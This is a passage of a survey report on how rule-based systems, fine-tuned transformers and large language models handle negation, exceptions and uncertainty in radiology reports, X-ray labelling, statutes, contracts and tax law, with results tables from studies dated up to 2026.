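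Fine-tuning helped less when a model had to draw conclusions from a negated sentence. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) studied tests in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Tropical Storm Debby is blamed for several deaths across the Caribbean" implies that a tropical storm has caused loss of life. If the storm "is not blamed", the conclusion no longer follows. They took 1,500 sentence pairs from three standard tests and added "not" to the main verb of one or both sentences, producing 4,500 new pairs.

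RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 91.6% on the original pairs from one of these tests, SNLI, but 51.9% on the new pairs containing negation, below the 56.5% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The weakness had not shown up in the original tests because only 1.2% of SNLI's sentences contained a negation, and in about half of the pairs with one, ignoring it still led to the right answer. Training on 70% of the new pairs raised the scores of BERT, RoBERTa and a third model on the remaining new SNLI pairs from 43–53% to 69–75%. On new pairs from MNLI, a test with longer and more varied texts, scores rose only from about 64% to 66–70%.

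These tests covered models from 2018 and 2019, which were far smaller than current ones. AbuSaleh, Hammerla and Mehler (2026), in *Learning to Detect Cross-Modal Negation*, cite later work in which pretrained models distinguished negated from affirmative statements better when given enough context, even without fine-tuning.

### NegBio's rules for sentence structure

*NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) still uses hand-written rules, but applies them to the grammatical links between words. A separate program first draws a *dependency graph*, which links each word to the word it depends on, and NegBio follows the links from the finding. In "Lungs are clear of acute infiltrates or pleural effusion", both findings depend on "clear" through "of", and a rule marks any finding in that position as absent, however many words come between. In the longer list "clear of focal airspace disease,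 pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", the effusion is too far from "clear" for the original NegEx to mark it as absent.

The graph also shows where a negation ends. One record in Peng and colleagues' tests describes a patient who "is not terribly cooperative and he is difficult to keep focused". A later version of NegEx, which had no word limit, applied "not" to the rest of the sentence and marked the difficulty as absent. NegBio applied it only to "terribly cooperative".

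On BioScope's radiology reports, NegEx had a precision of 70.6% and a recall of 98.7% for negations, and NegBio had 96.1% and 95.7%. On general clinical text distributed with NegEx's own code, the two were nearly equal, with F1 scores of 0.931 and 0.933. NegBio's large gain was therefore on radiology reports, which its developers had written the rules for.

NegBio depends on the program that draws the graph, and that program handles sentences poorly when radiologists leave out verbs, as in "No definite pleural effusion seen". NegBio also missed some double negatives, including "cannot exclude increasing pleural effusions". Its errors are easier to trace than a neural network's, though. *Radiology Text Analysis System (RadText)* (2022) describes software that uses NegBio and records which rule marked a finding as absent, so a person can look up and change that rule.

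### From reports to X-ray labels

Software that detects disease on X-rays has to learn from many labeled images, and only medically trained people can label them. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) took its labels from reports that radiologists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already written. Programs searched each report for eight diseases, and grammar-based rules like NegBio's discarded any disease that the radiologist had denied or doubted. The remaining diseases became the image's labels. The collection had 108,948 images, and an expanded version with 14 findings and 112,120 images became known as ChestX-ray14.

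If the rules miss a "no" or a "without", the image gets the wrong label. A sample report in Wang and colleagues' paper describes a nodule and adds that "the lungs are clear without infiltrate or effusion", but the image is labeled "Nodule" and "Infiltration". An image model trained on it would learn to label clear lungs as infiltration.

Wang and colleagues checked their method on hand-labelled reports from Indiana. Its precision for infiltration was 0.74, against 0.25 for MetaMap with NegEx, but about one infiltration label in four was still wrong. At the same rate, about 2,700 of the 10,317 infiltration labels in ChestX-ray8 would be wrong, though not all because of negation. The method also treats doubt as absence, so an image gets no pneumonia label if the radiologist suspects pneumonia but isn't sure.

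Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, point out that the NIH test images also have labels from an automatic program, so a model gets credit for reproducing the program's mistakes. Their own collection, also called CheXpert, has 224,316 images from Stanford Hospital, and radiologists labelled the validation and test images.

CheXpert's labelling program, which also uses rules on dependency graphs, distinguishes positive, negative and uncertain findings. It checks for phrases such as "cannot exclude" before it looks for negations. Otherwise, a rule that treats "exclude" as a denial would mark pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) as absent in "cannot exclude pneumothorax". A mention that matches no rule counts as positive, and one positive mention of a finding makes the whole report's label for it positive. So if a radiologist denies a pneumothorax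 twice and the program misses one denial, the image gets a positive label.

Irvin and colleagues compared their program with the NIH method on 1,000 Stanford reports. For pneumothorax, the two had nearly the same F1 on negation, 0.977 and 0.971, but on uncertainty their program scored 0.762 and the NIH method 0.167. Part of this gap may come from domain shift, because the program's developers had worked with reports from the same hospital.

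### What to do with an uncertain label

In CheXpert's training data, 15,658 imaging studies have an uncertain label for pneumonia and only 4,576 have a positive one. An image model usually learns from yes-or-no answers, so Irvin and colleagues tried five ways of handling the uncertain ones:

- *Ignore* leaves the uncertain labels out of the training.
- *Zeros* treats them all as absent.
- *Ones* treats them all as present.
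- *Self-trained* first trains a model without the uncertain labels, then replaces each of them with that model's estimate of the probability.
- *Three classes* trains the model to predict "uncertain" as a separate answer.

Three radiologists examined 200 imaging studies to provide the correct answers. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it.

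| Finding | Ignore | Zeros | Ones | Self-trained | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
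| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

The best method beat the worst by a statistically significant margin only for atelectasis and cardiomegaly. The results still suggest that the same uncertainty cue means different things for different findings. Irvin and colleagues think that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually believe it is there, which would explain why the "ones" method, which treats uncertain labels as positive, works best for atelectasis. The labelling program also marks both findings as uncertain in the very common phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", but radiologists who looked at such images often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not.

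Uncertain labels for the heart often have another cause. A radiologist may write that the heart's appearance is "unchanged", which could describe a normal or an enlarged heart, and the report alone does not show which. Researchers continue to train on these labels, and *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) lists the same five options.

### False alerts at Chi Mei Hospital

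Weng and colleagues' 2023 study examined the words that Chi Mei Hospital's computer system highlights for doctors in radiology reports. Many doctors rely on such help, since only 55.7% of clinicians in a survey cited in the study read radiology reports in full. The researchers searched for 12 of these alert words and collected 6,000 X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound reports. One radiologist marked every denial and every speculation that had nothing to do with an abnormal finding.

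Of the 11,480 alert words in the reports, 4,529 (39.45%) were in such statements. The share was 76% for "pneumothorax", 46% for "fracture" and 38% for "tumor".

An alert for each of these words would produce about 755 false alerts per 1,000 reports. In practice, hospitals would send fewer messages, because one report can mention the same disease several times and the researchers chose only reports that contained an alert word. Even so, about three in four pneumothorax alerts would be false. Doctors who notice this may check the alerts late or stop checking them, and miss a patient with a collapsed lung. Weng and colleagues warn of this effect, known as alarm fatigue.

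To filter out the false alerts, they fine-tuned nine transformers on 5,000 of the reports and tested them on the other 1,000, which they had selected with different alert words. The best was ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, which they trained to mark cue and scope in one step. They compared it with NegEx, NegBio and NegBERT, before and after adapting these three to the hospital's reports.

The test reports contained roughly 2,100 alert words. Readers can use the study's precision, recall and error counts to calculate how many false alerts each detector would let through and how many genuine or possible findings it would hide.

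| Detector | F1 before adaptation | F1 after adaptation | False alerts remaining | Findings wrongly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | about 530 | 0 |
| NegEx | 0.889 | 0.921 | about 22 | about 65 |
| NegBio | 0.587 | 0.826 | about 109 | about 68 |
| NegBERT | 0.393 | 0.981 | 16 | 4 |
| ALBERT | – | 0.991 | 4 | 5 |

NegEx would remove about 96% of the false alerts, but it would also hide about 65 findings that a doctor should see. The hidden findings can't be inferred from its F1 of 0.921.

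The detectors failed for different reasons. Of NegEx's 87 errors, 37 arose because it filtered out all speculation, including findings that the radiologist thought possible, instead of only irrelevant speculation. Another 21 came from triggers it did not recognise, and 16 were errors of scope, such as reading "No improvement of the tumor" as "No tumor". Of NegBio's 177 errors, 58 arose because it lost or misplaced the alert word, and 49 because a symbol, such as the one in "metastasis (−)", disrupted its grammatical analysis. About 14% of the denials in the 6,000 reports used symbols or abbreviations.

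Better rules would not have fixed every error, because NegEx and NegBio process each sentence separately. In one report, the radiologist notes no "evidence of large infarct" (tissue death from a blocked blood supply) and then suggests an MRI "to exclude hyperacute infarct if indicated". Read alone, the suggestion could mean that the radiologist suspects an infarct, but after the negative finding it is only a precaution. ALBERT and the retrained NegBERT made no errors on irrelevant speculation of this kind, probably because transformers can relate words across sentences. Weng and colleagues could not explain most of the errors these two models did make.

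ALBERT's score of 0.991 is weak evidence of how well it would perform at other hospitals, because it was trained and tested on reports from the same hospital, with one radiologist's labels as the standard for both. Weng and colleagues cite another study in which RoBERTa's F1 for negation fell from 0.95 on familiar text to 0.583 on unfamiliar text.

*Negation recognition in clinical natural language processing* (Argüello-González, Aquino-Esperanza and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for Spanish records, built at the company Savana, that combines rules with a neural network. An adapted NegEx runs first, and a small network then checks every finding the rules left as affirmed. In a public collection of 11,400 denied or doubtful findings, the network alone missed 2,765 and the combination missed 803. The collection had no affirmed findings, so the test could not measure how often the system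 wrongly marks an affirmed finding as denied or doubtful. On Savana's own test records, which included affirmed findings, adding the rules raised the F1 for denied and doubtful findings only from 0.83 to 0.85.

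## Exceptions in legal text before chatbots, 1986 to 2023

In a hospital record, "no" usually appears in the same sentence as the finding it negates, and a program succeeds if it labels that finding correctly. A program that reads law must also apply a rule to a particular person. The provision that reverses the result may be dozens of sections away and look like an ordinary definition. Computer scientists at Imperial College London encountered this problem in 1983 when they wrote a statute as a program.

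### The British Nationality Act as a program

The British Nationality Act 1981 lays down who is a British citizen. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe how one of them, a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into some 500 rules in two months, without expert legal help. They used the logic of Prolog, a programming language in which people write facts and if-then rules and the computer looks for a chain of rules that proves an answer. In slightly simplified form, section 1(1) of the Act becomes:

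X is a British citizen if

- X was born in the United Kingdom,
- the birth took place on or after the day the Act came into force, and
- at the time of the birth, a parent of X was a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions. It prompts the user for any facts it needs that aren't in the Act, such as Peter's date of birth. It can also display the rules behind its answer.

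Exceptions require a "not". Section 11(1) made British citizens of people who, just before the Act came into force, were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right to live in the UK. Section 11(2) excluded a certain group of them, unless they met a further condition. Sergot and colleagues wrote this as two rules:

- A person becomes a citizen under section 11(1) if they meet its conditions and *not* [section 11(2) prevents it].
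- Section 11(2) prevents it if the person belongs to the excluded group and *not* [the person meets the further condition].

Prolog handles "not" through *negation as failure*, which treats "not Q" as true when every way of proving Q fails. To decide whether section 11(2) excludes someone, the program tries to prove that it does. If it can't, it treats the person as not excluded, without proving this directly.

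### When silence can count as "no"

Negation as failure depends on the *closed world assumption* that anything not known to be true is false. This is sound if the program contains everything that could make a statement true. In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989), Kowalski pointed to section 37(4) of the British Nationality Act 1981, under which nobody can have the status of a Commonwealth citizen "otherwise than under this Act". If a program contains every route in the Act and a person qualifies under none of them, that person doesn't have the status.

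Not all law is closed in this way. Sergot and colleagues note that it is hard to find every provision that might bear on a case. Kowalski proposed that programmers declare which definitions are complete, and that the program infer "no" from silence only for those.

A patient's record is almost never complete. A program might have to establish "not [allergic to penicillin]" before it recommends the drug. If the record doesn't mention allergies, the search fails and the program concludes that the patient has none, although nobody may have asked. This is an unsupported denial, even though the program read the record correctly.

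The Act itself has a provision where the same inference goes wrong. Under section 1(2), a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The program therefore has to check that it can't show "this baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent". If the inner "not" also works by failure, the reasoning for a baby with unknown parents runs as follows:

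1. The program can't show that either parent qualifies.
2. It concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. It treats the contrary as shown and refuses citizenship.

Sergot and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of what the Act intends. They required evidence for the inner "not", so the program refuses citizenship on this ground only if someone has identified both parents and neither qualifies. Clinical software similarly needs to distinguish a symptom that a patient denied from one that nobody mentioned.

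### Rules that give way to other rules

A *defeasible* rule holds until a stronger rule defeats it. Three sections of the 1981 Act, as it then stood, give an example with two levels. The example concerns a child born in the UK in 1983 to unmarried parents, a British father and a mother who is neither British nor settled in the UK.

1. Under section 1(1), a child born in the UK to a British father is a citizen.
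2. Under section 50(9), a man is the "father" only of his legitimate children. This defeats the first rule, and the child is not a citizen.
3. Under section 47, a child becomes legitimate if the parents later marry. If they do, this defeats the second rule, and the father counts again.

A program that contains only section 1(1) happens to give the right answer for the child whose parents marry, but it gives the wrong answer if they stay unmarried, because it lacks the exception. Sergot and colleagues discovered such provisions one at a time and had to rewrite earlier rules to fit them. Once they had hundreds of rules, even a minor change could force a major restructuring.

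Missing information also has opposite effects depending on which condition it concerns. Under section 11, if nothing shows that a woman belongs to the excluded group, the program classifies her as a citizen. If she does belong to it and nothing shows that she meets the further condition, it classifies her as a non-citizen.

The wording of an exception can also mislead a programmer. Under section 40(5), the Secretary of State may not deprive a person of citizenship "unless" satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for that person to remain a citizen. Kowalski considers a plausible translation: if the minister has deprived someone of citizenship, then the minister is satisfied. A program with that rule would infer from every deprivation that the minister had a proper reason, so it would never restrain the minister. The correct translation adds "the minister is satisfied" as a condition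 to every rule that permits deprivation.

Logicians have since developed systems that keep exceptions separate and rank the rules by priority. *OpenExempt* (2026) describes Catala, a programming language for tax law that works this way. *Confidently Wrong* traces this kind of logic to 1980 and tests the language models of 2026 on the same "unless, unless" pattern.

Once someone has encoded an exception correctly, a logic program applies it without fail. Encoding is difficult because it takes experts who understand both law and programming. Starting in 2020, researchers tested whether neural networks could work directly from the legal text.

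### Exceptions in contracts

Koreeda and Manning collected 607 non-disclosure agreements through search engines and from filings with the US securities regulator. They wrote 17 statements that a lawyer might want to check, for example that the recipient may share some confidential information with some of its employees. For each statement, a model has to decide whether the contract entails it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and pick out the sentences or list items that support its answer.

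For example, the clause from the start of this report first states that the recipient "shall not disclose Confidential Information to any person or entity" and then adds the exception "except its employees or partners".

1. The ban covers "any person or entity", which includes employees. A reader who stopped here would say that the contract contradicts the statement about sharing with employees.
2. "Except" takes employees and partners out of the ban.
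3. The recipient may therefore share the information with employees, so the contract entails the statement. The clause doesn't contain the word "may", and the permission follows only from the limit on the ban.
4. A consultant who is neither an employee nor a partner is still under the ban. The same clause therefore gives opposite answers for employees and for such a consultant.

The contracts averaged about 2,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 86% of them exceeded BERT's limit of 512. Koreeda and Manning split each contract into overlapping windows and gave more weight to the windows in which their model found relevant sentences. The F1 scores in the table are averages over the 17 statements.

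| System | Accuracy | F1, contradicted statements | F1, entailed statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for each statement | 0.674 | 0.083 | 0.428 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.733 | 0.197 | 0.641 |
| Koreeda and Manning's model, large BERT | 0.875 | 0.357 | 0.834 |
| The same with DeBERTa, a later transformer that had also trained on other contracts | 0.892 | 0.405 | 0.859 |

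Because contradicted statements were much rarer, the weak scores on them had little effect on overall accuracy. Finding the right sentences was only part of the difficulty. In a simpler test without the "not mentioned" option, giving the large BERT model the correct sentences raised its F1 for contradictions from 0.492 to 0.620, still well below its 0.806 for entailed statements.

Koreeda and Manning call the pattern in the clause above *negation by exception*. The exception was in the same sentence or list item as the rule in 12% of the pairs of contract and statement, and elsewhere in the contract in 7%. At least one distant exception affected 44% of the contracts. Koreeda and Manning compared the model's accuracy with and without such exceptions, separately for cases where a contract gives the usual answer to a statement and cases where it gives the less common one.

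| Pairs of contract and statement | Accuracy, usual answer | Accuracy, less common answer |
|---|---|---|
| No exception in the same sentence | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Exception in the same sentence | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| No distant exception | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Distant exception | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The model did well when it could rely on what contracts normally say, but it was wrong every time a distant exception came with an unusual answer. That second result is based on about four cases at most. The analysis paired 61 contracts with 17 statements, and of the resulting 1,037 pairs, about 73 at most had a distant exception. The less common answer was correct in only 6% of those. The drop from 0.77 to 0.40 also depends on ten cases or fewer. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

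Definitions elsewhere in a contract can also change an answer. A clause may allow disclosure only to "Representatives", and another may define that word to include professional advisers. Koreeda and Manning found that such contracts were no harder for the model. However, the usual answer was correct for all of them, so the test could not reveal the kind of failure that the exceptions caused.

### The scope of "not" in court decisions

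Medical researchers had text collections with marked negation scopes from 2008, but Christen, Shaitarova and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Legalese*, knew of none for law. They had annotators mark the negation cues and scopes in 3,366 sentences from German and Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. Depending on the set, 36% to 54% of the sentences contained a negation. These shares are a poor guide to how common negation is in legal text generally, because the researchers had picked the decisions with the most negation words.

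The sentences and negation scopes were longer than in medical text. The French sentences averaged 49 tokens, compared with 28 in BioScope. In the decisions from Germany, the scopes covered half of all tokens, about twice the share in BioScope. Judges often attach several subordinate clauses to a negated main clause, and the annotators counted all of them as part of the scope.

Christen and colleagues trained multilingual transformers with NegBERT's method and gave them the cues, so the models only had to find the scopes.

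| Training text | Best average F1 on the court decisions |
|---|---|
| Medical, literary and review text in English and French | 0.716 |
| Court decisions in the other two languages | 0.867 |
| All of the above, plus decisions in the same language | 0.911 |

This is domain shift again, and training on roughly 1,000 labelled sentences per language from court decisions removed most of the gap. Differing definitions account for some of it, as they did with "afebrile" in the hospital records. In "the claim for restitution is not forfeited", the legal annotators counted "the claim for restitution" as part of the negation's scope. Models trained on the other collections often left the subject out, and the annotation rules for at least one of those collections, the French medical one, excluded it.

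The models also did poorly when a negation's scope was interrupted. One decision, for example, allows termination only at the end of the contract "and not at an earlier time". The "not" applies to the termination and to the earlier time, but not to the words in between.

The researchers also gave the sentences and cues to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with a short definition of scope and up to ten examples. Its F1 did not exceed 0.37 on any of the sets. They scored each word separately, so a partly correct scope still earned some credit.

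### GPT-3 and the tax code

Applying a statute takes much more than finding the scope of a "not". *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced a test of this broader skill called SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment. It has nine simplified sections of the US tax code, most of which state a general rule and then exceptions. Fifty of the provisions contain an exception or an instruction to replace one term or amount with another.

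SARA has 376 short cases. In 276 of them, the question is whether a provision applies. For example, Alice and Bob marry in 2012 and legally separate under a divorce decree in 2017. Under section 7703(a)(2), a person with such a decree doesn't count as married. The provision doesn't apply to Alice for 2012 because she had no decree yet. In the other 100 cases, the question is how much tax someone owes.

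Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the statutes and cases into Prolog by hand, and that program answered every case correctly. BERT and the other learned models scored between 47% and 55% on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the statute from the input hardly changed the scores, so the models were not using the law.

GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, reached 71% accuracy at best, compared with the previous best of 59%. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested ten prompts on the 100 yes-or-no test cases, with accuracy ranging from 38% to 71%. The best prompt gave the model the statute and the case without any examples. Without the statute, the same prompt scored 38%. Since 71% is the best of ten results on only 100 cases, it probably overstates the model's accuracy a little.

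GPT-3 often reasoned correctly and then chose the wrong provision. In one case, Alice marries Bob's father, and the question is whether she is related to Bob under the provision that covers a "father or mother". GPT-3 correctly identified her as his stepmother but answered yes, although the next provision covers stepparents.

GPT-3 also recognised eight of the nine SARA sections from their text, so it could have confused the simplified statutes with its memory of the real ones. To rule this out, Blair-Stanek and colleagues generated statutes from nonsense words. In one, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", each defined in turn. Asked whether a given subsection applied to a person, GPT-3 was right 78% of the time on the simplest of these statutes without examples. With two worked examples, it was right 100% of the time on the simplest statutes and 81% on the largest. Of its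 2,272 errors without examples, 2,204 were cases where it applied a provision that did not apply.

The tests show that GPT-3 could not reliably tell which provision covered a person, which a model must do before it can apply an exception. Neither test isolates exceptions, because the invented statutes had no negation and SARA's single score combines exceptions with dates, arithmetic and cross-references.

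Results on SARA have become harder to interpret. Its cases have been online since 2020, and later models may have seen them in training, so *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) tests for this and adds new rules and cases. The copy of SARA in *LegalBench* (2023), a widely used set of legal tests, is also incomplete. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), one question asks whether Alice owes $24,056 under section 1(b), but the copy omits the tax rates needed to answer it.

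Blair-Stanek and colleagues left the 100 tax-amount cases out of their GPT-3 tests because the model was poor at arithmetic with large numbers. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave these cases to GPT-5, which got 76 of them right to the dollar. They also tried the 1986 approach, having the model translate each case into Prolog and a Prolog program calculate the tax. When GPT-5 also had to translate the statutes, it got 53 right. Given hand-written Prolog statutes and five similar cases as examples, it got 86 right, and the older GPT-4.1 got 87.

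## Large language models as readers of medical negation, 2023 to 2026

To use NegEx, a hospital has to adapt the list of triggers, and to use a fine-tuned transformer, it has to label hundreds or thousands of its own reports. Large language models offered a possible way to avoid both tasks. They are transformers trained on far more text than BERT and then trained further to follow instructions, so a researcher can paste in a note and ask in plain words whether the patient has pneumonia. This written instruction, the *prompt*, may include a few worked examples (*few-shot*) or none (*zero-shot*), and the model itself stays the same either way.

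### The helmet study

Burford, Itzkowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status*, gave ChatGPT-4 a data file of 54,569 emergency department notes about people hurt on bicycles, scooters and similar vehicles, and asked it who had worn a helmet. For comparison, they searched the notes for phrases they had collected by hand, such as "no helmet" and "+helmet". The phrase search agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own reading of 400 notes, so it is a reasonable standard for the remaining notes.

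They tried three prompts in November and December 2023. The table shows how many patients ChatGPT put in the same group as the phrase search did, along with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Prompt | Time to prepare | Patients without a helmet (5,980) | Patients with a helmet (5,082) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: sort the notes into three groups | 5 minutes | 1,908 | 5,081 | 0.74 |
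| Medium: a definition and a few sample phrases for each group | 15 minutes | 3,856 | 532 | 0.53 |
| Long: every phrase from the search list | 240 minutes | 5,980 | 5,081 | 1.00 |

With the short prompt, ChatGPT recorded 4,072 patients without a helmet as wearing one. The notes said "unhelmeted" in 1,594 of these cases, "w/o helmet" in 543 and "not wearing helmet" in 197. ChatGPT never recorded a helmeted patient as unhelmeted. Among the patients whose helmet status it reported, it classified 84% as helmeted, while the phrase search gave 46%. A safety researcher who relied on the short prompt would have greatly overestimated helmet use.

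With the medium prompt, the model stopped making these reversals but moved 6,674 patients into the "unknown" group, including 1,614 whose notes said "helmeted". The long prompt worked only because someone had spent four hours compiling the phrases, and a simple search for those phrases could do the same job.

Even the long prompt was unreliable when Burford and colleagues ran it on five different days. On the first and last days, the answers were nearly identical and correct. On the other three, ChatGPT again recorded about 2,900 patients without a helmet as wearing one, although the prompt listed "unhelmeted" and "w/o helmet" as denials. Agreement across all five runs was still 0.91, because about 80% of the notes gave no helmet status and ChatGPT classified those the same way every time.

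The three bad runs produced exactly the same totals, probably because ChatGPT, which can write and run code, processed the notes with a short program instead of reading each one. A program that looks for "helmeted" will also find it inside "unhelmeted". If so, the study shows little about how well the model understands a note it reads directly, but the user gets a wrong table either way.

### Trained models against general ones

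Comparisons from 2024 and 2025 mostly favoured models trained for the task. Su, Babore and Kahn (2024), in *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, compared the rule-based program medspaCy with CAN-BERT on 984 reports from a US hospital group. Despite the title, CAN-BERT resembles NegBERT more than ChatGPT, and it can't follow instructions. Its developers trained it on intensive-care records and the 2010 i2b2/VA notes. Neither program was trained on this hospital group's reports.

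Medical students labelled 2,800 randomly chosen terms. MedspaCy and CAN-BERT each found just under 80% of the negated ones, but medspaCy was wrong about 569 of the 884 terms it marked as negated, compared with 94 of 405 for CAN-BERT. Their F1 scores were 0.492 and 0.777, far below the scores above 0.9 that rule-based systems and transformers had reached elsewhere.

Part of the drop comes from how Su and colleagues defined negation. They counted a term as negated only if the report explicitly said it was absent, so a program that read "No clear pneumothorax" as a denial was marked wrong. They also appear to have chosen CAN-BERT's cut-off score from its results on the test terms, which probably inflates its measured performance a little.

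*Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* (Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues, 2025) describes work in Stuttgart on German emergency notes. Data protection rules kept the notes on the hospital's own servers, so the team could use only models small enough to run there. They fine-tuned BioGottBERT, a BERT model for German medical text, on notes in which two annotators had marked symptoms, body parts and negations. Its F1 for negation was 0.84, compared with 0.35 for GLiNER, a general tool for finding named items in text, and 0.25 for Mistral-Nemo, a language model with 12 billion parameters.

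The size of that gap is uncertain because the researchers kept only about 22 of their 150 labelled notes for validation. They also asked the models to list negations as separate items, so a model could correctly interpret "keine Atemnot" as "no breathlessness" and still leave "keine" off its list. Diaz Ochoa and colleagues expect a larger Mistral model, run outside the hospital, to do better. Language may also matter. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (2025) reports higher accuracy in English than in German and Czech, which have freer word order.

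*Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) tested the widest range of systems, using the 2010 i2b2 test notes. The researchers all work for John Snow Labs, whose own medical text software was among the systems tested. The table shows F1 scores for two of the six assertion statuses.

| System | Absent | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned by the company | 0.975 | 0.759 |
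| BioBERT, fine-tuned by the company | 0.972 | 0.787 |
| NegEx | 0.897 | – |
| GPT-4o, with a prompt | 0.891 | 0.692 |
| Amazon's medical text service | 0.788 | 0.659 |
| Microsoft's medical text service | 0.761 | 0.583 |

The company's high scores are credible, because an outside group had already reached 0.972 and 0.786 with a similar BERT classifier. The competitors' scores are less reliable. The fine-tuned models were trained on i2b2's own training notes, whereas GPT-4o was tested with a single prompt written by the company, on notes whose medical terms had been disguised to protect the data. NegEx's score leaves out 616 of the 2,594 absent problems because the researchers couldn't match them to its output.

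GPT-4o did no better on plain denials than a program from 2001. It also did worse than the best 2010 contest entry, which scored 0.942 on a larger version of the test. The "possible" category remained the hard one for every kind of system, as it had been in 2010.

### GPT-5.3 Chat on radiology reports

Weng and colleagues published the most careful comparison so far in October 2026. They reused the 6,000 Chi Mei reports from their 2023 study, training transformers on 4,200 and testing every model on 1,200. A second physician independently labelled 1,000 reports, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.957.

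As in 2023, the labels treat irrelevant speculation like a denial, because neither should trigger an alert.

| Kind of statement | Example | Should the program remove it? | Passages in the 6,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial in a phrase or sentence | "without displacement" | Yes | 16,362 |
| Denial by symbol or shorthand | "(–) Metastasis" | Yes | 2,770 |
| Denial inside a word | "Nontumoral lesion" | Yes | 135 |
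| Speculation unrelated to an abnormal finding | "Suggest MRI to exclude hyperacute infarct if indicated", after a negative scan | Yes | 198 |
| Speculation about a possible finding | "acute infarct cannot be excluded" | No | – |

Each language model worked through a report as follows:

1. The model received the report, a prompt explaining the kinds of statement to remove, and up to ten labelled examples. It returned the report without those statements.
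2. A separate program lined up the answer with the original and blanked out whatever the model had deleted. It ignored any words the model had added.
3. The researchers checked which of the twelve alert words had survived.

The second step protects the doctor from invented text, but because of it, the scores don't measure how often a model invented any. They also don't measure whether a model found the exact scope of a denial. A model that removes "No US evidence of thrombosis" but leaves "at bilateral lower extremities" gets full marks, because the alert word is gone.

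The test reports contained 1,160 alert words that the models should have removed and about 1,225 that they should have kept. The last two columns of the table are estimates of how each model's errors divide between these two groups, based on its F1 score and its recall by type of denial.

| Model | F1 | Recall, phrases and sentences (982) | Recall, symbols and shorthand (169) | False alerts left in | Findings wrongly hidden |
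|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on 4,200 labelled reports | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.968 | about 11 | about 24 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat, ten examples | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.972 | about 17 | about 44 |
| Gemma 4, ten examples | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.815 | about 57 | about 42 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, ten examples | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.937 | about 61 | about 54 |

The other two trained transformers, Bio_ClinicalBERT and ALBERT, reached F1 scores of 0.984 and 0.982. GPT-5.3 Chat was close behind, but its errors tended to be the more dangerous kind. It missed about one in 28 of the findings that a doctor should see, compared with about one in 50 for BERT.

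With 840 or fewer labelled reports, the trained transformers did not differ significantly from GPT-5.3 Chat. With 1,260 or more, they were ahead by an average of 0.009, a difference that barely reached statistical significance.

GPT-5.3 Chat and ALBERT differ more clearly in cost. GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and $21.80 to process the 1,200 test reports, while ALBERT took 57 seconds and about one cent. At those rates, a million reports would cost roughly $18,000 with GPT-5.3 Chat and $10 with ALBERT. But ALBERT needs labelled reports first, and labelling all 4,200 by hand would take about 126 hours at three hours per 100 reports.

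Weng and colleagues therefore also tried *knowledge distillation*, in which a large model labels the reports and a small one learns from those labels. Labeling 4,200 reports with GPT-5.3 Chat cost about $76, and writing the prompt was estimated to take a radiologist 6 to 12 hours. Transformers trained on these labels scored between 0.949 and 0.972, against 0.977 to 0.985 for the same models trained on human labels. GPT-5.3 Chat made fewer errors than Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus, but the transformers trained on its labels were not significantly better than those trained on the other two models' labels.

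### Kinds of negation that models still miss

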